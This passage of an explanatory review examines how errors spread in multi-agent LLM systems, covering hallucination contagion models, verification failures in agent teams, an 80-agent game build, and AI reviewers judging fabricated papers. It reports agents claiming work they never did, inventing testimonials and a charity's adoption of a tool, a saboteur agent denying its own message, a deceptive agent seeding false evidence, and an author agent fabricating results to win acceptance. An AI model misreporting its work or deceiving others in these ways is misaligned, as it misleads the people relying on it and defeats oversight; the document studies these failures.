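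The high correlation means that the predicted and real curves rose and fell together, but the model's estimate of how many agents would end up correct could still be off by a substantial margin. The study's other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged about 0.04 for both versions. With two possible states, predicting 64% when the real share is 50% gives a divergence of about that size. The estimation also requires someone who knows the right answer in advance to label the agents' early responses.

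Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the share of agents in each state settles at the same value from any starting point if every switch between states has at least some minimum probability and these probabilities do not respond too strongly to other agents' answers. Under the first condition, the false answer never disappears, because some agents always switch to it. When agents respond too strongly to one another, the proof no longer applies, and an answer with an early lead may be able to take over. This could explain why the networks that exchanged only answers had such varied results.

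### A simplified example

A simpler equation, which comes from neither paper and uses invented rates, makes it easier to see when a false answer takes hold. Let h be the share of agents repeating one false answer. When any other agent updates, it reads one agent at random and copies the false answer with probability β if that agent is repeating it. An agent already repeating the answer drops it with probability γ. Then

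dh/dt = βh(1−h) − γh.

If agents copy a false answer at rate β = 0.3 and drop it at rate γ = 0.1, an answer held by 1% of agents initially spreads by about 20% per unit of time. Growth slows as fewer agents remain to copy it, and it stops when β(1−h) = γ, where h is the share of agents holding the answer. This gives h = 1 − γ/β, or two thirds. The answer reaches half of that share after about 21 units of time. If γ rises to 0.2, the final share falls to one third. If β is below γ, agents drop the answer faster than others pick it up, and it dies out.

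The ratio β/γ is 3 in the first case, so the first agent to repeat the answer passes it on to about three others before dropping it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines a similar reproduction number, borrowed from the study of epidemics. A hallucination fades when this number is below 1 and amplifies itself when it is above 1. Deliberate attacks can spread quickly in this way. Hammond and colleagues describe one in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, it would reach a million in 20 steps.

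Real agents also make mistakes without copying anyone. If β is 0.08 and γ is 0.1, a false answer that spreads only by copying should die out. But if 1% of the agents that don't hold it also reach it independently in each unit of time, it settles at about 21% of agents. Without copying it would settle at about 9%, so copying more than doubles the number of wrong agents even below the threshold.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines β as the probability that one agent's output leads another to treat a falsehood as a usable premise. β is likely to be higher when the reader has no evidence of its own, when the claim is stated confidently, or when several neighbours repeat it, since debating agents often switch to the majority's answer. An agent that reads many others also has more chances to pick up the error.

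γ should be higher when agents have a document that contradicts the false answer, or time and tools to check it. Jain and colleagues had agents reason in several steps and criticise their own answer between steps, and more steps led to a larger share of correct agents. Replacing a random 20% of the agents with GPT-4.1-mini also helped. These experiments measured the final shares, though, so they don't show whether the agents copied fewer errors or corrected more of them.

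### When central agents are wrong

The simplified equation treats every agent as equally likely to be read. Jain and colleagues' full model weights each agent by its number of readers. Suppose one agent exchanges answers with nine others that have no other contacts. A single wrong agent is 10% of this network, but it sends half of all messages if it is the central agent and one in 18 if it is an outer one.

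In experiments with Llama, more agents ended up correct when the researchers gave the right documents to influential agents, such as those at the start of a chain, near the root of a tree or with the most connections. Giving the documents to less influential agents made little difference. Putting an 8-billion-parameter model in the central positions and a 3-billion-parameter model elsewhere also helped.

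In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents form their own connections. Each network started with four agents and grew over 100 steps. At each step, agents wrote short pitches asking others to work with them, and the recipients decided whether to accept and how much communication to allow. The researchers then fixed the connections and ran five rounds of question answering, averaging the results over 50 questions.

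False claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network than those from agents at the edge, which often stayed there. True evidence from central agents also reached more of the network and led other agents to correct their answers.

The size of this effect is hard to judge because Zhang and Krishnamurthy plot the shares without stating them in the text. Their caption also describes a different comparison, between networks in which the more capable agents are central and networks in which they are not. Every agent in this test ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash, so it is unclear what made some of them more capable. The paper does give exact figures for a separate equation, with an average relative error of about 10 to 11%, but it predicts how prominent each type of agent becomes, not how errors spread.

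The network in effect rewarded plausibility, since agents became central and gained the most influence by sounding reliable. Recipients were instructed to accept agents they judged reliable, based on the "persuasiveness, representativeness, and confidence" of the pitch. They had no record of whether a sender's past answers were right.

In one comparison, some agents explained answers and others verified them. The explainers generally became more influential, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. Reducing the flow of messages from explainers to verifiers led to modestly more correct answers in this kind of network. A similar reduction made the results worse in networks where the more reliable agents were already central.

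However, the program that ran the experiment partly shaped the networks. It was more likely to introduce agents to a type that already had many connections, so part of the advantage of being popular came from the experiment's design. Recipients could also see the name of the sender's model, and may have preferred GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1-mini because of its name rather than its pitch.

### Retelling along a chain

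In a chain, each agent receives only the previous agent's text. An agent given an altered fact cannot compare it with the original, so it is unlikely to correct the error unless its model has already learned the fact.

The news-rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues was a chain of this kind, and correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% after eight rewrites. If the proportional loss was the same each time, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers. That might go unnoticed in a single rewrite, but over eight it removes more than a third of the correct answers.

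*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested a different task, in which models translated news articles back and forth between English and languages such as French or Thai. Longer chains distorted the articles more, and adding languages or models often increased the distortion. The variety that can help when models answer separately may therefore do harm in a chain, where each model adds its own changes to the same text.

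*Lost Before Translation* (2026) asked people to read either an original text or a version that had passed through 100 AI retellings. Readers found the retold versions more polished and credible, but these were less factually accurate and presented a narrower range of perspectives. Anyone who selects text by how convincing it sounds may therefore choose the version furthest from the source. Repeated rewriting by the models was enough to produce this result, without any reward for credibility. However, a real system would rarely pass a text through so many agents.

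The instructions can also affect how much of a message a chain appears to lose. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a test where 15 GPT-3.5 agents pass on a message, some told to do so "as accurately as possible" and others told simply to relay it. The paper warns that the first wording may make the models look more faithful than they are by default. In a real system, though, telling agents to be accurate is an easy precaution. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) also varied the task, in chains of 50 retellings with six models, to see how instructions affect how texts change.

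### Whether falsehood spreads more easily than truth

The chain experiments cannot settle whether agents prefer falsehoods, because a false statement inserted at the start might have disappeared just as quickly as a true one.

The best evidence that falsehood has an advantage comes from *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), which studied groups whose members each held part of the evidence. Honest groups could combine their information and recover the facts, but one deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence did substantial damage. The other agents accepted false evidence more readily than true evidence and passed it further. Honest agents sometimes kept repeating it after the deceiver had left. In the simplified equation, a false answer persists without its original source when β is larger than γ.

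But the false evidence may have had advantages besides being false. A deceiver can offer a complete, convincing-sounding answer, while agents have to assemble the true answer from evidence held by several of them. Agents that prefer simple, complete claims would then spread the false answer faster even if they didn't prefer falsehoods.

The network experiments better fit the explanation that agents pass on whatever they receive. Central agents spread true evidence as well as false claims, and correct documents had more effect when influential agents held them. A fairer test would start true and false statements of equal length, confidence and completeness at equally central agents, and measure how long each persisted.

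In *When Truth Is Distributed*, adding agents with no evidence of their own made groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but the groups became uncertain instead of finding the right one. This is still an improvement if an uncertain group can pass the question to a person or look for another document.

The paper recommends that systems keep first-hand evidence separate from repeated claims and record where each claim came from. Otherwise, an agent that sees ten matching answers cannot tell whether nine were copied from the first. The record would need to identify the original source. A label that gave only the number of agents that had stated a claim could make the problem worse, because models in Imel and colleagues' tests gave extra weight to such labels.

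## Agent teams that accept unfinished or incorrect work

Agents in a work team pass each other code, documents and test results, and each agent has to judge whether what it receives is finished and correct. In a typical software team, one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third reviews it. If the reviewer approves the program because it looks complete, mistakes in it can reach the user even though several agents approved the work.

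### A taxonomy of team failures

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, which are full records of what agents wrote and did during a task, from seven open-source frameworks for running agent teams. Two of the frameworks, MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. Others fixed bugs, solved maths problems or operated apps. The teams failed between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates don't show which framework is best because the tasks differed.

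Six experts first read about 150 traces without a fixed list of failures to look for, and sorted the problems they found into types. Three annotators then labelled the same five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with new traces each time. In the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

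p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 97% of labels and chance alone would give 75%, κ is 0.22/0.25 = 0.88.

This agreement is strong, but it covers only 15 traces and comes from people who had just spent about ten hours settling their differences. Agreement was 0.79 on two frameworks that were not used to develop the definitions. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had marked about 83% of the failures it reported.

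The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is over (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
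| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several. They don't show how often each type caused a task to fail. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes slightly different shares of 42%, 37% and 21%, which it attributes to an analysis of just over 200 traces.

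### Reviews that miss the specification

In one run, ChatDev produced a chess program that passed the agent team's review phases but had bugs that made it unusable. The code compiled, but the agents had not checked it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewing agents made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled or still contained to-do comments, even when their prompts told them to be thorough.

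A chess program from MetaGPT shows how tests can miss unfinished code. The programming agent wrote rules for how pawns move and left a comment, "Add more piece logic here", where the rules for the other pieces should have been. The team's tests then put a knight, a bishop, a rook, a queen and a king on the board and checked that the program accepted one move by each. They did not check that it refused illegal moves by these pieces, so a program that let a rook move anywhere would have passed.

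Agent teams sometimes skipped even simple checks. One maths problem listed eight quiz scores and asked for a forgotten ninth, given that all nine averaged 70. The agent counted ten quizzes rather than nine and answered 130 instead of 60. Its partner, whose job was to keep the conversation going, only told it to continue.

In another case, an agent reviewed a correct solution and still gave the wrong answer. The problem asked how many hours of work remained for a painter who had finished 5 of 12 rooms, at 7 hours a room. The correct answer was 49, but the agent had answered 14. When it reviewed another agent's correct solution, it objected to the calculation 84 − (7 × 5) and said it should have been 84 − 35, which is the same thing. It agreed that 49 hours remained and rated its confidence in this review at ten out of ten, but its final answer was still 14.

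Some agents accepted work that no agent had done. In HyperAgent, a framework for fixing bugs, one agent described its test output as just an example, and the planning agent thanked it for running the test. In another run, an editing agent reported a code change it had never made.

Poor checking also occurred in successful runs. According to the o1 labels, incorrect checks occurred in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed runs. For MetaGPT, the figures were 17% and 28%. These percentages imply only about 30 runs for each framework, so the differences amount to a few runs.

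*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to newer models and found a much wider gap. For Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For Kimi-K2, they appeared in 83% and 43%. Part of any such gap is unavoidable, because equally careless reviewers will wrongly approve more work in runs that contain more mistakes.

### Attempts to improve the checking

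Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on ChatDev and on AG2, a framework they used for maths. The first was to improve the prompts. In ChatDev, the new prompts allowed only senior agents to end a discussion and required reviewers to look for unusual cases specific to the task. In AG2, they prompted the agent to verify its solution step by step.

They also restructured the teams. ChatDev's work now went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews, or until it reached the maximum number of rounds. AG2 got a separate problem solver, coder and verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

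| Team and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding exercises) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, school maths | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school maths | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The paper reports ChatDev's gains on the small programs as 9.4% and 15.6%, meaning percentage points. On 32 tasks, that is three and five more working programs, which could partly be due to chance. ChatDev still failed 19 of the 32 tasks after the more successful change.

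The AG2 results are more reliable because the team repeated each test six times on 200 problems. Better prompts raised accuracy by about five points with both models. Adding a verifier agent produced a similar gain with GPT-4o but no statistically significant difference with GPT-4. A second agent was therefore no better at checking than a single prompt that asked for a check. In both frameworks, final approval still depended on one model's judgment of another's work, and LLM judges have their own biases.

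### Whether stronger models check better

The teams ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with some runs on GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and two open models. These models are all several generations old. Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, and studies from later that year use models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not eliminate the failures, because many come from how the team is organised.

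Their results for the two open models partly support this. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is much better at programming than CodeLlama-7B, and the table shows the total number of failures o1 found in 100 runs of each.

| Framework | Type of failure | CodeLlama-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Verification | 137 | 130 |
| | All others | 443 | 83 |
| ChatDev | Verification | 161 | 29 |
| | All others | 640 | 264 |

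In MetaGPT, the stronger model eliminated most of the other failures but almost none of the verification failures, so verification failures rose from 24% to 61% of the total. In ChatDev, verification failures fell by more than four fifths. ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing, so a stronger model may help most when the team sets aside time for checking. But the frameworks also differ in other ways, and two models are too few to confirm this.

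Later work found similar problems in newer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that could consult a stronger model, and verification failures were still common when these agents failed to fix real software bugs. The agents often ignored the advice if the system, rather than the agents, decided when to consult. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents that gave a confident probability even though the later agents had not checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

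The largest study of recent models is *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026). It covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with private documents and tools. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The researchers found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about documents and websites on trust.

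One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. Once an agent had made such a false claim, the rest of the team tended to accept it and stop trying. In an antitrust case, the lead agent's report listed an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet as "not reviewed because not provided". Two other agents had these files, but the lead agent had never contacted them. Agents mostly contacted one another when the task named the missing document. In larger teams, lead agents often submitted the final work before the others had replied.

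Some of this trust was unavoidable. In one group of scenarios, only one agent could browse the web, so the others could not have fetched the page themselves, though they could have requested more evidence or asked a different agent. The study also found contradictions within final records. One incident report, for example, named the right computer in its text but a decoy in the scored field.

### How much a central checker helps

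*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with and without a central checker. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks such as financial analysis and software repair. In an independent team, each agent works alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent divides the work and checks the results before combining them. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some discussion between agents.

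The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread, because the paper defines error amplification in two ways. At the level of whole tasks, it is

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single),

where P is the share of tasks completed successfully. The 17.2 is a trace-level factor, which estimates from the tokens in the traces how much extra work results from failures of coordination. The task-level column below is calculated from the average success rates.

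| Team | Success rate | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent teams therefore failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. The single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3.

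The paper is also unclear about what the trace-level factor measures. It defines the factor in terms of coordination failures but elsewhere describes the same number as individual mistakes reaching the final output. Independent agents have the highest factor, even though they never communicate and the paper counts zero coordination failures for them. The factor also did not significantly predict team performance after the analysis controlled for other measures (p = 0.658).

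The idea behind it is still reasonable, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets it out in a simpler model. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each part is wrong with probability p, and one wrong part makes the whole job fail. An unchecked team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four agents and p = 5%, this is 18.5%, or 3.7 times the failure rate of one unchecked agent. If a checker catches and corrects a share d of the errors, p becomes p(1 − d). At d = 70%, the team fails 5.9% of the time, or 1.2 times as often as one unchecked agent. In this model, a team can fail at most n times as often as one agent, so an amplification factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, and the teams in the main experiments had no more than four.

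Counts of specific errors are clearer evidence that checking helps. Agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%, and accumulated numerical errors from 23.2% to 18.3%. But centralised teams did not complete more tasks than a single agent on average, and decentralised teams, which had no central checker, did slightly better. The orchestrator also divided the work, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of checking from those of planning.

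Results depended much more on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, a centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task set in Minecraft, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. One agent looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, and a checker can't make up for dividing work unnecessarily.

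### Eighty agents building a game

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic asked much larger teams, of 10 to 80 Claude agents, to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. The teams worked for 12 hours.

Anthropic measured how many pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, the agents merged into the project. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests when running Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Many of the changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Agents running newer models merged most of their pull requests.

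The second measure, code sharing, shows how some of the newer models managed this. For each file an agent worked on, it takes the share of the code that other agents wrote, then averages these shares, giving more weight to files that are mostly the agent's own. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had low scores. They avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, so their high merge rates are not good evidence of teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a fairly high level of sharing.

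The games were poor with every model. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, had confusing interfaces, and were very difficult to learn. Anthropic also tried giving the agents fixed team roles and making one agent chief executive, but neither made much difference.

The merge rate is a proxy that improved without a matching improvement in the product. A merged change fits into the shared code and has been accepted by the group, but it can still make the game worse. This shows what could go wrong if a company judged agents' productivity by their merged changes, although the agents here were not gaming the measure, since no one trained or selected them on it.

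Anthropic reports no scores for the games and does not compare them with one built by a single agent. Some of the later games may have been better in ways its general description leaves out. The company partly blames the failure on the models' poor taste in games, which a better merging process would not fix.

### Reports of work that no agent did

In the AI Village, models from several companies share a group chat, and each has a computer with internet access. They work for a week or more on open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. The project is run by AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the project looks for behaviour that standard tests may miss. It began with four agents working two hours a day and later grew to 27 working eight hours a day.

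The setup has no comparison group, the agents influence one another, and people sometimes step in, so it is not an experiment. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* presents striking cases that Tekofsky selected from AI Digest's own records. They show that agents misreport their work, but not how often.

Several agents reported progress they had not made. Claude Sonnet 3.7 said it had sent outreach emails and set up web pages for its online shop, until a fan wrote to point out that it had done neither. It also claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. Claude Opus 4 built web pages with no working functions, tested one superficially and reported success. Opus 4.1 said it was winning at mahjong when it had not matched any pairs of tiles.

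In the clearest case of a false claim spreading through the team, the agents had built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and they emailed charities about it. Heifer International turned it down. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, the agents wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that Heifer had adopted it, and finally that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim and a rejection that Opus 4.1 had received itself.

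The agents also made things up when promoting a puzzle game, where they had no such message to repeat, so Sonnet 4.5's message cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game, and Sonnet 3.7 added invented testimonials. In two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails on these two projects, and most of the emails contained false statements. Most of the addresses were also invented, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

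Tekofsky says Gemini 2.5 Pro was perhaps the most honest agent, since its seven emails were accurate. But the Claude agents usually sent five to ten emails before they started making things up about the game, so seven may be too few for a fair comparison. In the records of 16 models, AI Digest found no reasoning in which an agent said it intended to lie and then lied. It is therefore unclear whether the agents were deceiving people or had lost track of what was true.

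The way agents store memories may add to the confusion. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how an agent updates its memory file after every 40 actions and shortens the file when it gets too long. This process can preserve a note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" but lose the details of the check. The agent then starts its next session from that note and has little reason to check again. OpenAI's o3 had a related habit of inventing placeholder details, such as a user name, and later treating them as real.

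Kozobarich also reports that when one agent announced it was finishing for the day, others sometimes followed and stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early after repeatedly promising to make progress, and the organisers added an automatic reminder for idle agents.

In one case, another agent did check a report. The agents had voted publicly on whether o3 should stay in charge of a project, and o3 announced that it had won without looking at the votes. Sonnet 3.7 used a simple verifier, a count of the votes, and found that nine of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position.

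A record doesn't help if the agents stop believing it. In a later game with secret saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the group chat that it was one of them, then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 cited the message and its timestamp, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

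## AI-written research judged by AI reviewers

A reviewer agent in a software team can run the program it receives, but a reviewer of a research paper usually has only the text from which to judge whether the experiments took place and support the conclusions. When one language model writes the paper and others review it, the reviewers can accept it because it seems plausible, even if it is wrong.

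In the full loop, an author agent writes a paper, and reviewer agents score it and list its weaknesses. The author agent then revises the paper, and the cycle repeats until the score is high enough. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated research systems already write, criticise and rewrite papers this way.

The pressure in this loop comes from selection and doesn't require changing any model's weights. If a reviewer objects that the evidence is thin, the author agent can run more experiments or reword the passage so that the evidence sounds stronger. Either may raise the score, but rewording takes less work.

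### AI papers and reviews at conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review full papers. Submissions have grown very quickly. ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026.

Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned the papers and reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. It classed 21% of the reviews, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated. TechStory reports that 199 of the papers, about 1%, were fully AI-generated and another 9% were more than half AI-written.

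These figures imply about 76,000 reviews of 20,000 papers, or nearly four reviews each. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, only about 40 papers would have had four AI-generated reviews and no human ones, and about 2% of all reviews would have been AI-generated reviews of mostly AI-written papers. AI-written papers with no human reviewer were therefore probably rare at this conference, although it was common for AI to be used in only the writing or only the reviewing.

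The detector rarely mistakes purely human text for AI text. It marked none of more than 10,000 reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). But that check does not show how the detector treats reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Saha and colleagues that detectors often label such reviews as AI-written. Some of the 21% may therefore contain human judgments that a model reworded.

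Rules against AI use are hard to enforce. ICML 2026 prohibited some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported using one in a prohibited way. The organisers hid instructions in some papers that told a model to insert particular phrases in its review. They caught 398 reviewers this way and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted.

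Some conferences use AI review officially. AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside the human reviews. ICLR 2026 uses language models to screen papers before review, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

### Invented papers that AI reviewers accepted

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could write unsound papers that AI reviewers would accept. The author agent, which ran on GPT-5, did no experiments. It invented results for a given topic, drew charts from them and wrote a complete paper. It tried to make each paper convincing by using one of five general strategies, or all five at once.

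Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) each gave every paper an overall score, and the system averaged the three. Jiang and colleagues set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They chose an average of 7 to match the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%. They set the lower threshold at 6.67, above which they estimated that a real paper had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by people. Because the scores are whole numbers, a one-point increase from one reviewer moves a paper from the lower threshold to the higher one.

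| What the paper relied on | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated results | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Impressive-looking statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A flawed proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

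The paper's headline figure of 82% is for exaggerated results at the lower threshold. Even at the higher threshold, every group of invented papers matched or exceeded the 31.7% target for real submissions. Exaggerated results probably did best because they would have been impressive if real, and the reviewers had no way to check them.

Reviewers often raised a concern about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. The o3 model raised most of the concerns, and it gave passing scores to roughly a third of the papers it flagged (26% to 52%, depending on the group). The rate for o4-mini was 50% to 100%, but it flagged so few papers that its 100% rate for exaggerated results is based on only about four papers.

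A reviewer can reasonably mention a minor doubt and still recommend a paper, and GPT-5 labeled which comments counted as integrity concerns. More seriously, nothing in the system connected a concern to the acceptance decision. Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper is accepted.

When the reviewers were also asked to look for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. These rates cover all 100 papers, so some of the additional accepted papers may have been real. The best detector, o3, flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones. The other two models flagged none of the invented papers.

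No people reviewed the invented papers, so the experiment does not show whether human reviewers would have done better. The AI reviewers also could not run code or search the literature, and newer models might notice more.

The author agent never saw the reviewers' scores or revised a paper in response, which made the test easier for the reviewers. The lowest acceptance rate for invented papers at the higher threshold was 32%. If each paper had that chance independently, an author agent that wrote four and submitted the one its own copy of the reviewers scored highest would succeed 79% of the time. Papers on the same topic would probably have similar scores, so the real gain would be smaller, but revising papers to address the reviewers' comments could increase it.

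### What sways AI reviewers

AI reviewers seem to prefer papers written by models. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three different reviewer models gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human-written ones. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the AI paper, the researchers had two people judge each pair without knowing who wrote what. People preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the AI paper in 10, with 3 ties. That difference could easily be chance, but the people clearly did not share the models' strong preference.

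An AI reviewer's apparent preference for AI-written papers may come from the style of the text or from general leniency. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 papers and found that the model inflated the ratings of weaker papers, while its ratings of stronger papers were closer to the human ones. If AI-written papers are weaker on average, a lenient reviewer will seem to favour them even if it has no preference for AI text. However, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI assistants consistently chose options that a model had presented, so some of the preference may be real.

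The authors' reputation also affects AI reviewers' judgments when it is visible to them. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites a study in which identical papers were more likely to be rejected when they named a less prestigious institution. *Prestige over merit* (2025) points out that human reviewers have similar biases. Hiding the authors' names, as AAAI-26 did, is a simple precaution with both kinds of reviewer.

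The wording of the instructions can greatly change an AI reviewer's verdicts. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama-3.3-70B judged whether research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, it recognised all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, so its approval gave almost no information about whether a proposal was sound. With a stricter prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates rose from 52.7% to 65.0%, so the model became more accurate as well as harsher.

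People tend to give longer reviews higher ratings. Kim and colleagues found that an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a 0.20 increase in the quality rating from ICML's area chairs, the researchers who oversee reviewers, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Longer reviews may be better, but in an earlier NeurIPS experiment they cite, people also gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding anything useful. If developers train or select AI reviewers on such ratings, they may reward length.

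### Choosing between research proposals

An automated research system also has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and that researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Other researchers' scores agreed with it 77% of the time, the estimate of human accuracy. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst model about 41%.

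A model that guesses between two options is right half the time on average, but its score on a particular test will vary. The standard deviation of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points.

A guessing model would get between 37 and 55 of the 92 pairs right (40% to 60%) about 95% of the time. Fable 5's score is at the edge of this range. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one would get 55 or more right. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs.

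Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more computation for reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing.

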